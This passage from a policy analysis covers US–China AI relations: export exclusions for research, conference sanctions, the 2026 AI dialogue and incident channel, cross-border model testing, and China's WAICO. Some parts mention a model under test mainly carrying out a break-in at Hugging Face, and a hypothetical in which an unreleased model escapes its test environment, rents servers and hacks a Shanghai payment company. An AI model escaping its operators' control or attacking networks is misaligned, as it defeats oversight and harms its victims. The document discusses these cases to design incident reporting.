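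Model weights fit poorly under the rulings that protected source code. The Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that programmers write source code for people to read. People don't write a model's weights by hand and can't read a trillion of them, so weights are more like the object code that a computer runs. Researchers who study models could reply that they share results by exchanging weights, and that the Sixth Circuit protected source code because programmers communicate with it. Neither court considered anything like a trained model.

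Encryption also mainly protects its users. The Ninth Circuit noted that restricting it could harm the privacy of everyone who sends email or shops online. A method that makes models better at breaking into networks has no such benefit for the general public, although defenders could use it to test their own systems.

Anyone with a personal computer could run encryption software, but a method for training frontier models is of little use without thousands of advanced chips. Publishing such a method therefore mainly benefits a few companies, several of them Chinese, which makes it easier to argue that publication helps a particular rival. The need for chips also means that the US government can limit the rival's use of a paper by restricting its access to chips, without censoring the paper.

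The leading American AI companies often choose to keep their methods secret, unlike the cryptographers whom officials stopped from publishing in the 1990s. OpenAI, for example, left the model's size, architecture and training method out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Narrower exclusions for published research would therefore affect university researchers and open-weight developers more than the companies whose methods China would most like to have.

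### Conferences and sanctions

In March 2026 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, came close to excluding major Chinese companies. Its new handbook said the conference could not provide services such as peer review and publishing to sanctioned organisations. The handbook linked to a database that included the Entity List and a list of companies with alleged ties to China's military, according to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*. The policy would have excluded researchers at Tencent and Huawei, who regularly present papers at the conference.

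Senior researchers resigned in protest, and the China Computer Federation called for disengagement unless the rule changed, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reported that China's largest federation of science and technology professionals then announced a boycott. NeurIPS (2026) apologised, saying the link covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. It replaced the link with one to the Treasury Department's list of sanctioned people and companies, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*.

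The original handbook would have excluded papers that U.S. export rules allow, because the Entity List does not restrict fundamental research. Conference organisers may not know this, and they see wrongly admitting a sanctioned author as more dangerous than wrongly excluding a lawful one. A legal exemption therefore protects researchers only if the institutions they depend on understand it.

### Funding and movement

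The U.S. government can also discourage joint research by attaching conditions to grants, without changing the export exclusions. The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, a U.S. House bill from May 2026, would bar scientists from using federal money to collaborate with organisations on any of 14 government lists, or with individuals associated with them. Collaboration would include writing a paper together, sharing data and jointly supervising a student. The Entity List is one of the 14, so the bill would deny funding for joint work with organisations on it even when the work needs no export licence. Agencies could grant waivers case by case.

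The bill's sponsors say American taxpayers should not pay for research with institutions that support China's military, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer-Funded Research from China*. Their argument covers only public funding, but a university group that depends on federal grants may have to stop such research without it.

Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment has barred scientists from using NASA funds for bilateral work with China. The White House budget office has proposed a rule that would in effect extend that bar to every federal agency, according to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. The proposal drew nearly half a million comments, and about 88% of the 50,000 that the Post analysed were negative. People who object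 to a rule are more likely to write in, so this does not measure opinion among scientists in general. As of August, the government planned to bring the rule into force in December 2026.

Scientists can already lose Pentagon funding for fundamental research if they receive support from a Chinese institution on a Pentagon list, according to AAU, an association of research universities. China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) reported that the Pentagon added some of China's most prominent universities to its research blacklist in 2026. Congress dropped a wider bill, the SAFE Research Act, from the defence law for 2026. According to the American Institute of Physics, physicists and universities opposed the bill, which would have denied grants to researchers with loosely defined "affiliations" with hostile foreign entities and required applicants to disclose five years of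 collaborations, gifts and travel.

Visa policy has been less consistent. In May 2025 the State Department said it would revoke the visas of Chinese students in critical fields, but three months later President Trump said 600,000 Chinese students were welcome. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, but the decline began long before either statement. The figure covers people from every country, so it doesn't measure the effect of American policy towards China.

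Some joint work on AI safety has continued. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a prize essay from 2026, argues that cooperation in governance research has intensified. Its examples include five meetings of leading American, Chinese and other scientists since October 2023, and a 2025 statement of safety research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries. These show that researchers still meet and agree on problems, but the essay does not count joint papers or experiments, so its evidence for an increase is weak.

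### Whether to narrow the exclusions

The argument for narrowing the export exemptions for published research is that they suit fields where a paper takes years to become a product. An AI developer can test a published training method within days. If the method halves the computing needed for a given result, it doubles what a company can do with its existing chips, which undoes part of the effect of chip controls. A foreign government can benefit from this without breaking any law.

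BIS could act on this without abolishing the exclusions. It already makes exceptions to them for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to produce a gun. An exception for the weights of a dangerous model would resemble the one for gun files, since both weights and gun files are ready to use. An exception for papers would be much harder to defend in court and to apply, because the same improvement in training can help a model write poetry or code for cyberattacks.

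Supporters of the exclusions can argue that secrecy harms research. If a company reports that a new training method stops models from deceiving users, outsiders need to know the method to test the claim. The Ninth Circuit found that some cryptographers had begun to censor themselves because they feared annoying the officials who decided on their licences. Without the exclusions, AI researchers would have the same reason for caution.

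Narrower exclusions would also make foreign researchers harder to employ, because more of their colleagues' work could require a licence before they saw it. The June order briefly had this effect at Anthropic. A graduate student who could not join a group's main project or publish the results would have good reason to study elsewhere.

China also produces much of the research that Americans would lose if Beijing responded in kind. CIW News' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.*, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that China produced 17.8% of the world's AI papers in 2024 and received 20.6% of citations, while the United States produced 7.3% and received 12.6%. The average American paper was therefore cited about one and a half times as often as the average Chinese one. The index also shows that China had 41 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

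Chinese researchers had 812 papers on responsible AI, which includes safety and bias, accepted at selected conferences in 2025, while American researchers had 394. A year earlier, the Americans had led by 788 to 322. Such a sudden reversal may partly reflect how Stanford chose or classified the papers, so it is weak evidence of a lasting shift.

### How parity changes the balance

Suppose American developers know ten useful methods that Chinese developers lack, and Chinese developers know two that American developers lack. If everyone publishes, the Chinese side gains ten methods and the American side gains two, so the gap narrows. If each side instead knows six methods the other lacks, publishing gives each side six, so both have better models and neither gains on the other.

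Each side would do better still, at least for a while, if it read the other's papers and published nothing. This temptation remains at parity. Americans aren't the only ones who feel it, since some Chinese scholars want to keep some frontier technology unpublished. If both governments gave in to the temptation, each would lose six methods and gain no advantage.

Developers with equally capable models may also benefit differently from the same paper. The leading American companies have far more computing power, so they can try a published idea at a larger scale. But a method that reduces the need for computing power may be more useful to a Chinese developer that is short of chips.

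Parity would also weaken the government's position in court. Under the Sixth Circuit's standard, officials would have to show that suppressing an American paper reduced a real harm, which is difficult if Chinese researchers already know the method or are about to find it. The government would have a stronger case for suppressing a discovery that nobody else had made and that was dangerous in itself, such as a way to train models to design pathogens. Even then, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests that the government should write a narrow rule, decide quickly and let a judge review the decision.

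## The U.S.–China AI dialogue and incident channel

Washington can restrict chips, models and research funding by itself, but it needs Beijing's cooperation to get early warning of a dangerous AI failure in China. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither government explained in its announcement what counts as an incident or who has to report one.

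### From Geneva to Shenzhen

According to Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and discussed the technology's risks and its global governance. That November, President Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that nuclear weapons must always remain under human control. After President Trump returned to office, his 2025 meeting with Xi in Busan led to a general statement that the two countries would continue to cooperate on AI.

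After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to open an official dialogue on AI, according to Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Tech Policy Press wrote in mid-July that it might begin within days, but it took two more months. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), although they had held earlier AI talks in Geneva. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents related to national security.

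Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On the morning of the summit, 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Late the next evening, the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

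Trump and Xi discussed AI again on 19 November while attending a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Comparing the two governments' accounts

The September announcements are nearly identical, except that they use different names for the technology. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The accounts of Shenzhen differ much more from each other.

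| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the technology | super intelligence (SI) | artificial intelligence (AI) |
| Purpose of the dialogue | exchange views on risks and benefits | the same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | for SI incidents | for AI incidents |
| Guardrails, at Shenzhen | Trump: both want "at least minimum guardrails" | not mentioned |
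| Human control, at Shenzhen | Bessent: humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi: AI must always remain under human control |

Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with his preferred term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said China had agreed to use the new term, but China's announcement refers to AI. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi speaks of artificial intelligence, and only Trump's paraphrased remarks contain the Chinese words for super intelligence.

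The difference is harmless as long as both governments mean the same thing. But AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. A formal agreement would have to specify that the term includes ordinary AI, or an official could argue that a failure of today's models is not an "SI incident".

The dates are also ambiguous. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took "the next exchange" to mean the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the exchange took place, in a conversation that also covered trade and Taiwan. If the governments meant a separate session between officials, it is unclear whether the dialogue has met since New York. Xinhua's reports on Shenzhen do not mention such a session, and neither did Bessent in the interview that Reuters reported afterwards.

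### What Shenzhen produced

The American claims about Shenzhen come from two television interviews. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured minimum guardrails but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Without a definition, the guardrails do not require developers to change anything. On the same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

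Bessent's claim is more specific but varies in scope. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on his CNBC interview, he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing which vehicle to hit, but the second might not, since one strike is hardly a major operation. It is also unclear what "involved" means. An officer could examine each target, or could approve a plan in advance and leave the software to carry it out.

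Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), in the version on the Chinese government's English website, reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but it does not mention military AI. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, which fits both that call and the 2024 nuclear agreement. But Washington cannot easily hold Beijing to a promise that appears only in an American official's interview. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

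The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. The plan would be an obvious place to record the AI commitments, but Xinhua does not say it will include them.

### What an incident channel needs

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a working model for an AI incident channel. Governments negotiated it in 1986 after the Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours about Chernobyl, and the United States and China are both parties. It obliges governments to report at once any accident in which a release of radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's safety. They may report other accidents voluntarily, including those involving nuclear weapons. Each country names a contact point that is available at all hours, and governments can share information in confidence.

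The September announcements contain none of these four elements. Berkowitz notes that they do not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Defining an AI incident is harder than defining a radioactive release, which instruments can measure. The channel could cover only cases in which an AI system acts outside its operator's control. That would include the July break-in at Hugging Face, which was mainly the work of a model OpenAI was testing. It would exclude the Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign of 2025, because Anthropic's agent was doing what the hackers wanted. It would probably also exclude the autumn attacks on South Korean banks, for the same reason.

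Bessent's phrase, "incidents related to national security," could cover accidents, attacks by criminals or terrorists, and deliberate attacks by states. But no government will notify a rival of its own spying, so if the definition included state attacks, both sides would expect to break the duty to notify. A more realistic definition would cover the first two and leave state operations to other talks.

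The governments also have to decide whether notifying each other of incidents should be required or optional. Optional notification is easier to agree on, but officials would be most tempted to stay silent about the most embarrassing incidents. A requirement is hard to enforce because the developer may be the only one who knows that its model misbehaved. This is less of a problem when the harm crosses a border, because the victims will probably notice it, and the responsible government then has a reason to explain before they draw their own conclusions.

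A contact point is useful only if somebody answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the country. For AI, the person who answers must also be able to act quickly, for example by getting a company to disconnect its servers. The officials who led the New York talks handle finance and trade, so they would have to delegate this work to people who defend networks.

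The last requirement is protection for secrets. A useful warning may reveal what an unreleased model can do, how a company monitors it, or which software flaw it exploited. Without rules on who may see this information and how they may use it, officials will tend to say as little as possible.

### A hypothetical intrusion

Suppose an American developer is testing an unreleased model over a weekend with its safeguards reduced. The model escapes its test environment, rents servers in Singapore and uses them to break into a payment company in Shanghai.

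The developer is the first to know about an incident. The September announcements commit the two governments to set up a channel but do not require companies to tell either government anything. OpenAI might volunteer the information, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the UN Security Council in September for fast, shared incident reporting, according to Roytburg. Another company might consult its lawyers for two days before reporting.

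Once officials in Washington hear of the intrusion, they have to decide whether to report it to Beijing. On Saturday evening they might know only that the model contacted a server in Singapore. If they report every such event, Beijing will receive many false alarms and may stop paying attention. If they wait for proof, Chinese investigators may trace the intrusion to an American company before anyone warns them, and reasonably suspect that American intelligence was behind it.

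The officials must then decide whom to call. China's internet regulator, police and armed forces all have some responsibility for network security, and each would see the call differently. A police officer might treat it as a crime report, while a military officer might suspect a deception. The servers are in Singapore, which is not a party to the arrangement, so someone has to call Singapore too.

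Deciding what to include in the warning is the hardest part. The Shanghai company needs to know the addresses of the attacking servers, when the intrusion began and which flaw let the model in. If American banks use the same software and no patch exists yet, describing the flaw to Beijing could give Chinese hackers a way into those banks. Washington could send only the addresses and keep the flaw secret until a patch is ready. The company could then block the known servers, but the model could rent others and use the same flaw to get back in.

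Even if a warning is complete and honest, Beijing cannot check that the model acted on its own, and Washington could make the same claim to cover a deliberate operation. American logs would help Beijing check, but they would reveal how the developer tests its models. Washington has another reason to hesitate, because nothing in the announcements stops Beijing from using the warning as the basis for sanctions against the developer.

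The channel would work even less well if criminals in a third country attacked an American hospital with a Chinese open-weight model. Moonshot or Z.ai would have no record of the attack, because the criminals would be running their own copy of the model. Washington would learn of the attack first and Beijing would have nothing to report, so a rule requiring the developer's country to give notice would not help. Washington could still use the channel to ask for help understanding the model or finding the attackers.

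The two governments could address most of these problems, though not all, by making notice compulsory when an AI system escapes its operator's control and affects the other country, and optional in other cases. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident works in much the same way. They could also agree on a short first message that contains only addresses and times, and practise sending it before an incident occurs.

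### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that the dialogue should aim for "AI safety in parallel", in which the United States and China each make their own AI safer because they think it is in their own interest, whatever the other does. Talks would help by giving both sides better safety methods and a clearer idea of each other's practices, while binding agreements would be welcome but not necessary.

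According to Sheehan, each country can learn from the other. American researchers have more experience testing models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Chinese officials have spent four years building a system that requires developers to register and test their models and sets detailed rules for labelling AI-generated content and for companion chatbots. Sheehan thinks Washington could learn from how China runs registration and writes technical standards, but does not want it to copy China's controls on speech.

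This approach does not require trust. When Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, the Americans can usually tell by asking detailed questions whether they have thought about it. Sheehan expects the approach to reduce the pressure to race, since leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume it has none.

The talks could also do the opposite. If they show that one side has few safeguards, the other may decide that slowing down is too risky. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hold back innovation, so Chinese officials might well conclude that American developers are under little legal pressure to be careful. Sheehan's plan depends on both governments wanting safety for their own reasons, and talks can only strengthen that desire if it already exists.

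Tech Policy Press proposes a similar start, in which the two sides would share information about risks and ways to test for them without being expected to agree at first, but the proposal is meant to lead to common testing before release.

Sun wants to start with the principle of human control over nuclear weapons. The United States and China could ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, then extend it to other weapons with a strong deterrent effect. Sun considers a full ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. The two countries could instead divide the process from deployment to launch into steps and identify those at which AI is too risky. Because these systems are so secret, Sun would leave much of the detailed work to unofficial talks between scholars and retired officers.

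Outside the military, Sun lists several dangers that both countries face, including loss of control over advanced systems, biological weapons and terrorist use of AI. Sun hopes the two countries will come to see each other as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. The list overlaps with American concerns, which suggests that choosing topics for the dialogue will not be difficult. But Sun also proposes sharing open-source technology and basic algorithms to help poorer countries catch up, which many in Washington would regard as giving away capability.

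### Delay and leakage

Sceptics fear that China will use the dialogue to gain time or information. A negotiating government also has a reason to postpone anything that might upset the other side, and Trump has suggested that this may be why the Commerce Department was slow to act against Megaspeed. In November, however, Washington announced its rule on rented computing power three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which suggests that it was not holding back to protect the talks.

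The fear of leakage applies especially to Sheehan's proposal. To test whether a model can design a pathogen, experts write tasks that the design would require and define good answers. A developer could use the same material to train a model to design one. Sheehan concedes that the line between improving safety and improving capability is fine, and suggests a rule of thumb. A technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure safety that precisely, so officials would have to rely on judgement. Where sharing the tasks seems too risky, Sheehan would have them discuss only their general approach to testing.

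A simpler doubt is that the talks will achieve little. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult. This is a good reason not to expect a treaty soon, but a weaker reason to doubt the incident channel, which does not require either country to compete less.

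### Trading chips for safety

Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests before the Washington summit, according to Roytburg. An obvious deal would therefore be for Washington to allow better chips if Beijing promises stricter safety measures. Such a deal is easier to propose because Bessent and He lead the talks on both trade and AI.

A supporter of such a deal can argue that Washington has little else that Beijing wants. If the controls will lose some of their value at parity anyway, it makes sense to get something for them beforehand.

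Sheehan opposes any such bargain and says the United States should walk away if this is all Chinese officials want. AI safety is a continuing technical problem, and a government that works on it only as a concession will do it badly. The exchange would also be uneven, because China could keep the chips for years but stop testing its models at any time, possibly without Washington noticing.

Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen suggest there was no deal. Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and Bessent said Trump had taken a "very firm line". Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, so permission to buy more would probably not persuade Beijing to give up much. Beijing would presumably want more advanced chips, which would be a bigger concession for Washington.

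Washington would do better to offer licences to rent chips than licences to buy them, because both sides could back out of a rental. It could let a Chinese company use a foreign data centre on condition that outside experts tested the resulting model, and withdraw the licence if the company refused the tests. Beijing might still reject the offer, because it would make Chinese developers depend on American permission.

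Washington could also avoid the problem by trading safety measures only for other safety measures, such as one country's test results for the other's. Keeping chips out of the talks would prevent a dispute over chip licences from closing the incident channel. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan warned that measures taken in the name of safety must not become a way to deny countries technology, and this approach would not resolve that complaint.

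### Whether parity makes agreement easier

A lead gives a developer time to test its models carefully. If American developers are seven months ahead, they can spend an extra three months testing a model and still release it four months before a Chinese model matches it. At parity, the same three months would put them three months behind, unless Chinese developers waited as well. A joint delay is therefore more valuable at parity, because neither side can delay alone without falling behind. Cheating is also more tempting, because even a short head start would put the cheater in the lead.

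American companies already worry about this. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American developers to keep their lead. A government that thinks this way will probably respond to parity by trying to regain the lead before it considers limits on both countries. Binding limits would also require verification.

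An incident channel is much less sensitive to the state of the race, because sending a warning does not delay anyone's next model. Parity may even help, by making a duty to report accidents fairer. While American developers have the strongest unreleased models, most accidents with such models are likely to happen in the United States, so the duty would fall mainly on Washington. Once both countries are testing equally dangerous models, each will have as much to report as the other.

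Parity makes it harder to share detailed warnings. A rival can infer roughly how capable an unreleased model is from a report that it broke out of its test environment. A country with comparable models could use that information to decide whether to release its own early, while a country that is far behind can do little with it. At parity, both governments would therefore have more reason to keep the first message short.

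## International standards and the World AI Cooperation Organization

To warn each other about AI incidents, officials in Washington and Beijing have to agree on what counts as one. Engineers usually settle such definitions in technical standards. A standard for AI can define terms, describe how to test a model, list the records a developer should keep or explain how a company should manage risk. Compliance is voluntary unless a law, a contract or a buyer requires it.

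A hospital can impose that requirement with one line in a tender, and legislators can impose it on a whole market. The EU writes general duties into law and leaves the details to European standards bodies. EUbusiness notes that a company that follows the resulting "harmonised" standards can presume its product complies, which makes the product easier to sell in the single market. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments should also generally base their technical regulations on suitable international standards, where these exist.

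### Who writes AI standards

Much of the work takes place in an AI subcommittee that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has run since 2017 with its electrical counterpart, the IEC. ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, and any member interested in a subject may join the committee that handles it, according to CalConnect, a software consortium that works with ISO. ANSI, a private organisation, represents the United States and runs the subcommittee's secretariat, while a government agency represents China. Many of the people who draft the texts work for technology companies.

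Each country has one vote. A standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 40 participating countries voted, a draft would need 27 votes in favour, and 11 against would defeat it. Neither the United States nor China could pass the draft alone, but either could block it if ten other countries also voted against it.

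The subcommittee's standards include ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms, ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on risk, and ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. Auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The audit examines how a company assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects mistakes. It does not measure how well Claude can break into a network, and no ISO standard limits that ability.

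### What each government tests

China requires any company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion to carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. A standards committee issued detailed requirements in 2024, which became a national standard in 2025. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering risks that range from incitement against the state to discrimination. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set it should answer, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything. The standard is formally voluntary, but a company that ignored it would struggle to register.

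These tests mostly concern what a model tells its users, while CAISI's mostly concern what it can do. A model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview could pass the Chinese tests if it gave acceptable answers. China's national framework from September 2025 does list loss of control and help with weapons among the risks, but the framework is guidance, and the registration rules don't set a comparable test for either.

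CAISI's testing is voluntary for American developers, though the June order against Anthropic gave them a reason to cooperate. CAISI can test Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission once the weights are released.

Since November 2024, an international network has connected the testing institutes of the United States, Britain, the EU, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. China is not a member. In the network's joint exercises, several institutes tested the same model and found that small differences in method could change the results, so even experts from friendly governments have found such testing hard to align. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposes that Chinese and American experts discuss evaluation and safety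 testing together.

### How two countries could accept the same cyber test

CAISI and a Chinese government laboratory would have to agree on the claim they are testing before they could accept each other's results on a simulated company network, like the one British and American testers used for Kimi K3. The claim might be that a model can take over an undefended network of 20 machines without human help. They would also have to define "help", since a tester who restarts a stuck agent has arguably helped it.

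The laboratories would then have to fix the conditions. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts has a

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

chance of succeeding at least once in ten. One laboratory could honestly report 10% and the other 65% for the same model. They would also need the same limit on tokens, the same software tools and the same rule on whether to switch off safeguards.

Sharing the test network itself is riskier, because a developer that obtained it could train on it. Each laboratory could instead keep a private network and use a shared public one to check that the two are about equally hard. Both sides need to use the same model for that check, so an open-weight model would suit it best. Testers can compare hashes to confirm that they have the same file.

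Ten attempts each would be too few to compare the laboratories' results reliably. If the American laboratory succeeded once and the Chinese laboratory four times, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time even if the two laboratories worked identically. A hundred attempts each would resolve most such doubts. At $1,500 an attempt, the upper limit for Kimi K3, they would cost each laboratory at most $150,000.

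The two governments would also have to decide what accepting a test result commits them to. Washington could accept a Chinese measurement and still apply its own limit, so a model might pass in one country and fail in the other. Each government would need the right to inspect the other's methods, repeat a suspicious test, and stop accepting results if the other refused an inspection or repeat test. A developer can change a model within weeks, so the governments would have to agree which changes require a new test.

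In computer security, more than 30 governments similarly recognise each other's certificates for products such as firewalls and smart cards under the Common Criteria arrangement. It mostly covers the lower levels of scrutiny, and China has not joined. However, American and Chinese test bodies both belong to an international scheme for electrical goods, in which a safety report from one country can support certification in another. Accepting such a report does not require either country to trust the other with military secrets.

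Open-weight models are the easiest place to start. A Chinese laboratory could test a model before release and publish its report with a hash of the weights. After the release, CAISI could use the hash to confirm that the weights were the ones tested, then repeat the tests. CAISI would discover a false report too late to stop that release, but the discovery would discredit the laboratory's next report. Closed models can't be checked this way, and neither government is likely to give the other's testers access to its most capable unreleased systems.

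*Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a policy paper on Cambridge University's Bennett School website, supports starting with something as narrow as a single cyber test. It draws on 714 policy documents from the UN, the WTO, the OECD and NATO, and recommends cooperation in specific domains over a comprehensive agreement on principles.

### What China founded in Shanghai

China's main initiative on international rules is much broader. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Li warned of an AI "monopoly" and offered countries of any size a role, as Outlook Business reported in *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

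The agreement created the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. It is meant to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes how WAICO will work. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council may admit observers and set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. None of these powers would let WAICO inspect a developer or delay a model's release. Its three priorities are to build members' AI capacity through training, technological cooperation and joint research; to match countries that need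 AI with suppliers; and to support the UN's work.

RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting an open-source ecosystem. For example, a working group could write a common test for medical chatbots that Laos and Zambia include in their tenders.

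Eight more countries joined within weeks, and SESEC lists the 37 members at that point.

| Region | Members |
| --- | --- |
| Asia, including Russia | 16: Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
| Africa | 13: Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
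| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5: Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Europe | 3: Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

These countries hold roughly 40% of the world's population, though a Chinese centre estimated nearly half. More than two in five of their people live in China. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that there were 38 members by 19 August.

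WAICO is not yet fully operational. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first member to ratify it and was still working to get the organisation running, Xinhua reported in Chinese.

### The case for joining

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, a loose term for developing countries. At the same conference, according to Stanciuc, Xi said that no single country should monopolise AI and compared AI development to a symphony. A week later China gave the UN a position paper centred on "digital sovereignty", the idea that each country may choose its own path in digital technology.

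That idea appeals to governments that saw Washington cut off Fable 5 overnight. Many of them have no frontier developer, little computing power and few people who can test a model. Training, a free open-weight model and help adapting it to a local language are worth having, whatever China's motives. At the conference, officials promised to provide the world with high-performance open-source models and speed up work on important standards, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026).

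The founding agreement does not guarantee a supply of open models. It encourages countries to build an open-source ecosystem together but does not oblige Moonshot or Alibaba to publish anything, and Beijing spent part of the summer discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models.

According to *WAICO emerges* (Hárs, 2026), the United States, every EU country, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India did not sign. Hárs attributes India's absence partly to Pakistan's membership and partly to India's interest in European regulation. Hárs also suggests that debts to China left Kenya and Ethiopia little choice but to sign. Debt alone cannot explain much, because only ten African countries signed at first, and Angola, one of China's largest African borrowers, was not among the first 37 members. Hárs found no discussion of human rights in the statements about WAICO, apart from a reference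 to safe use.

The UN's position is ambiguous. Its secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of a Chinese initiative from 2023, according to Xinhua. He also said AI could not be governed by a handful of countries or companies. Hárs points out that these remarks did not explicitly endorse WAICO.

### The American objection

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China is building a parallel institution whose rules it will set, and that WAICO would challenge the British and American testing institutes. They wrote this three days before the signing, in a section that they say Anthropic's Claude largely drafted. The organisation that followed has no testing laboratory and has announced no programme of model evaluations, so the comparison with the institutes does not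 fit.

Their concern about technology transfer is stronger. They compare WAICO with Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. Joint research and training could likewise improve the AI skills of Russia's or Iran's armed forces. Sharing open weights through WAICO would add little, since those governments can already download them.

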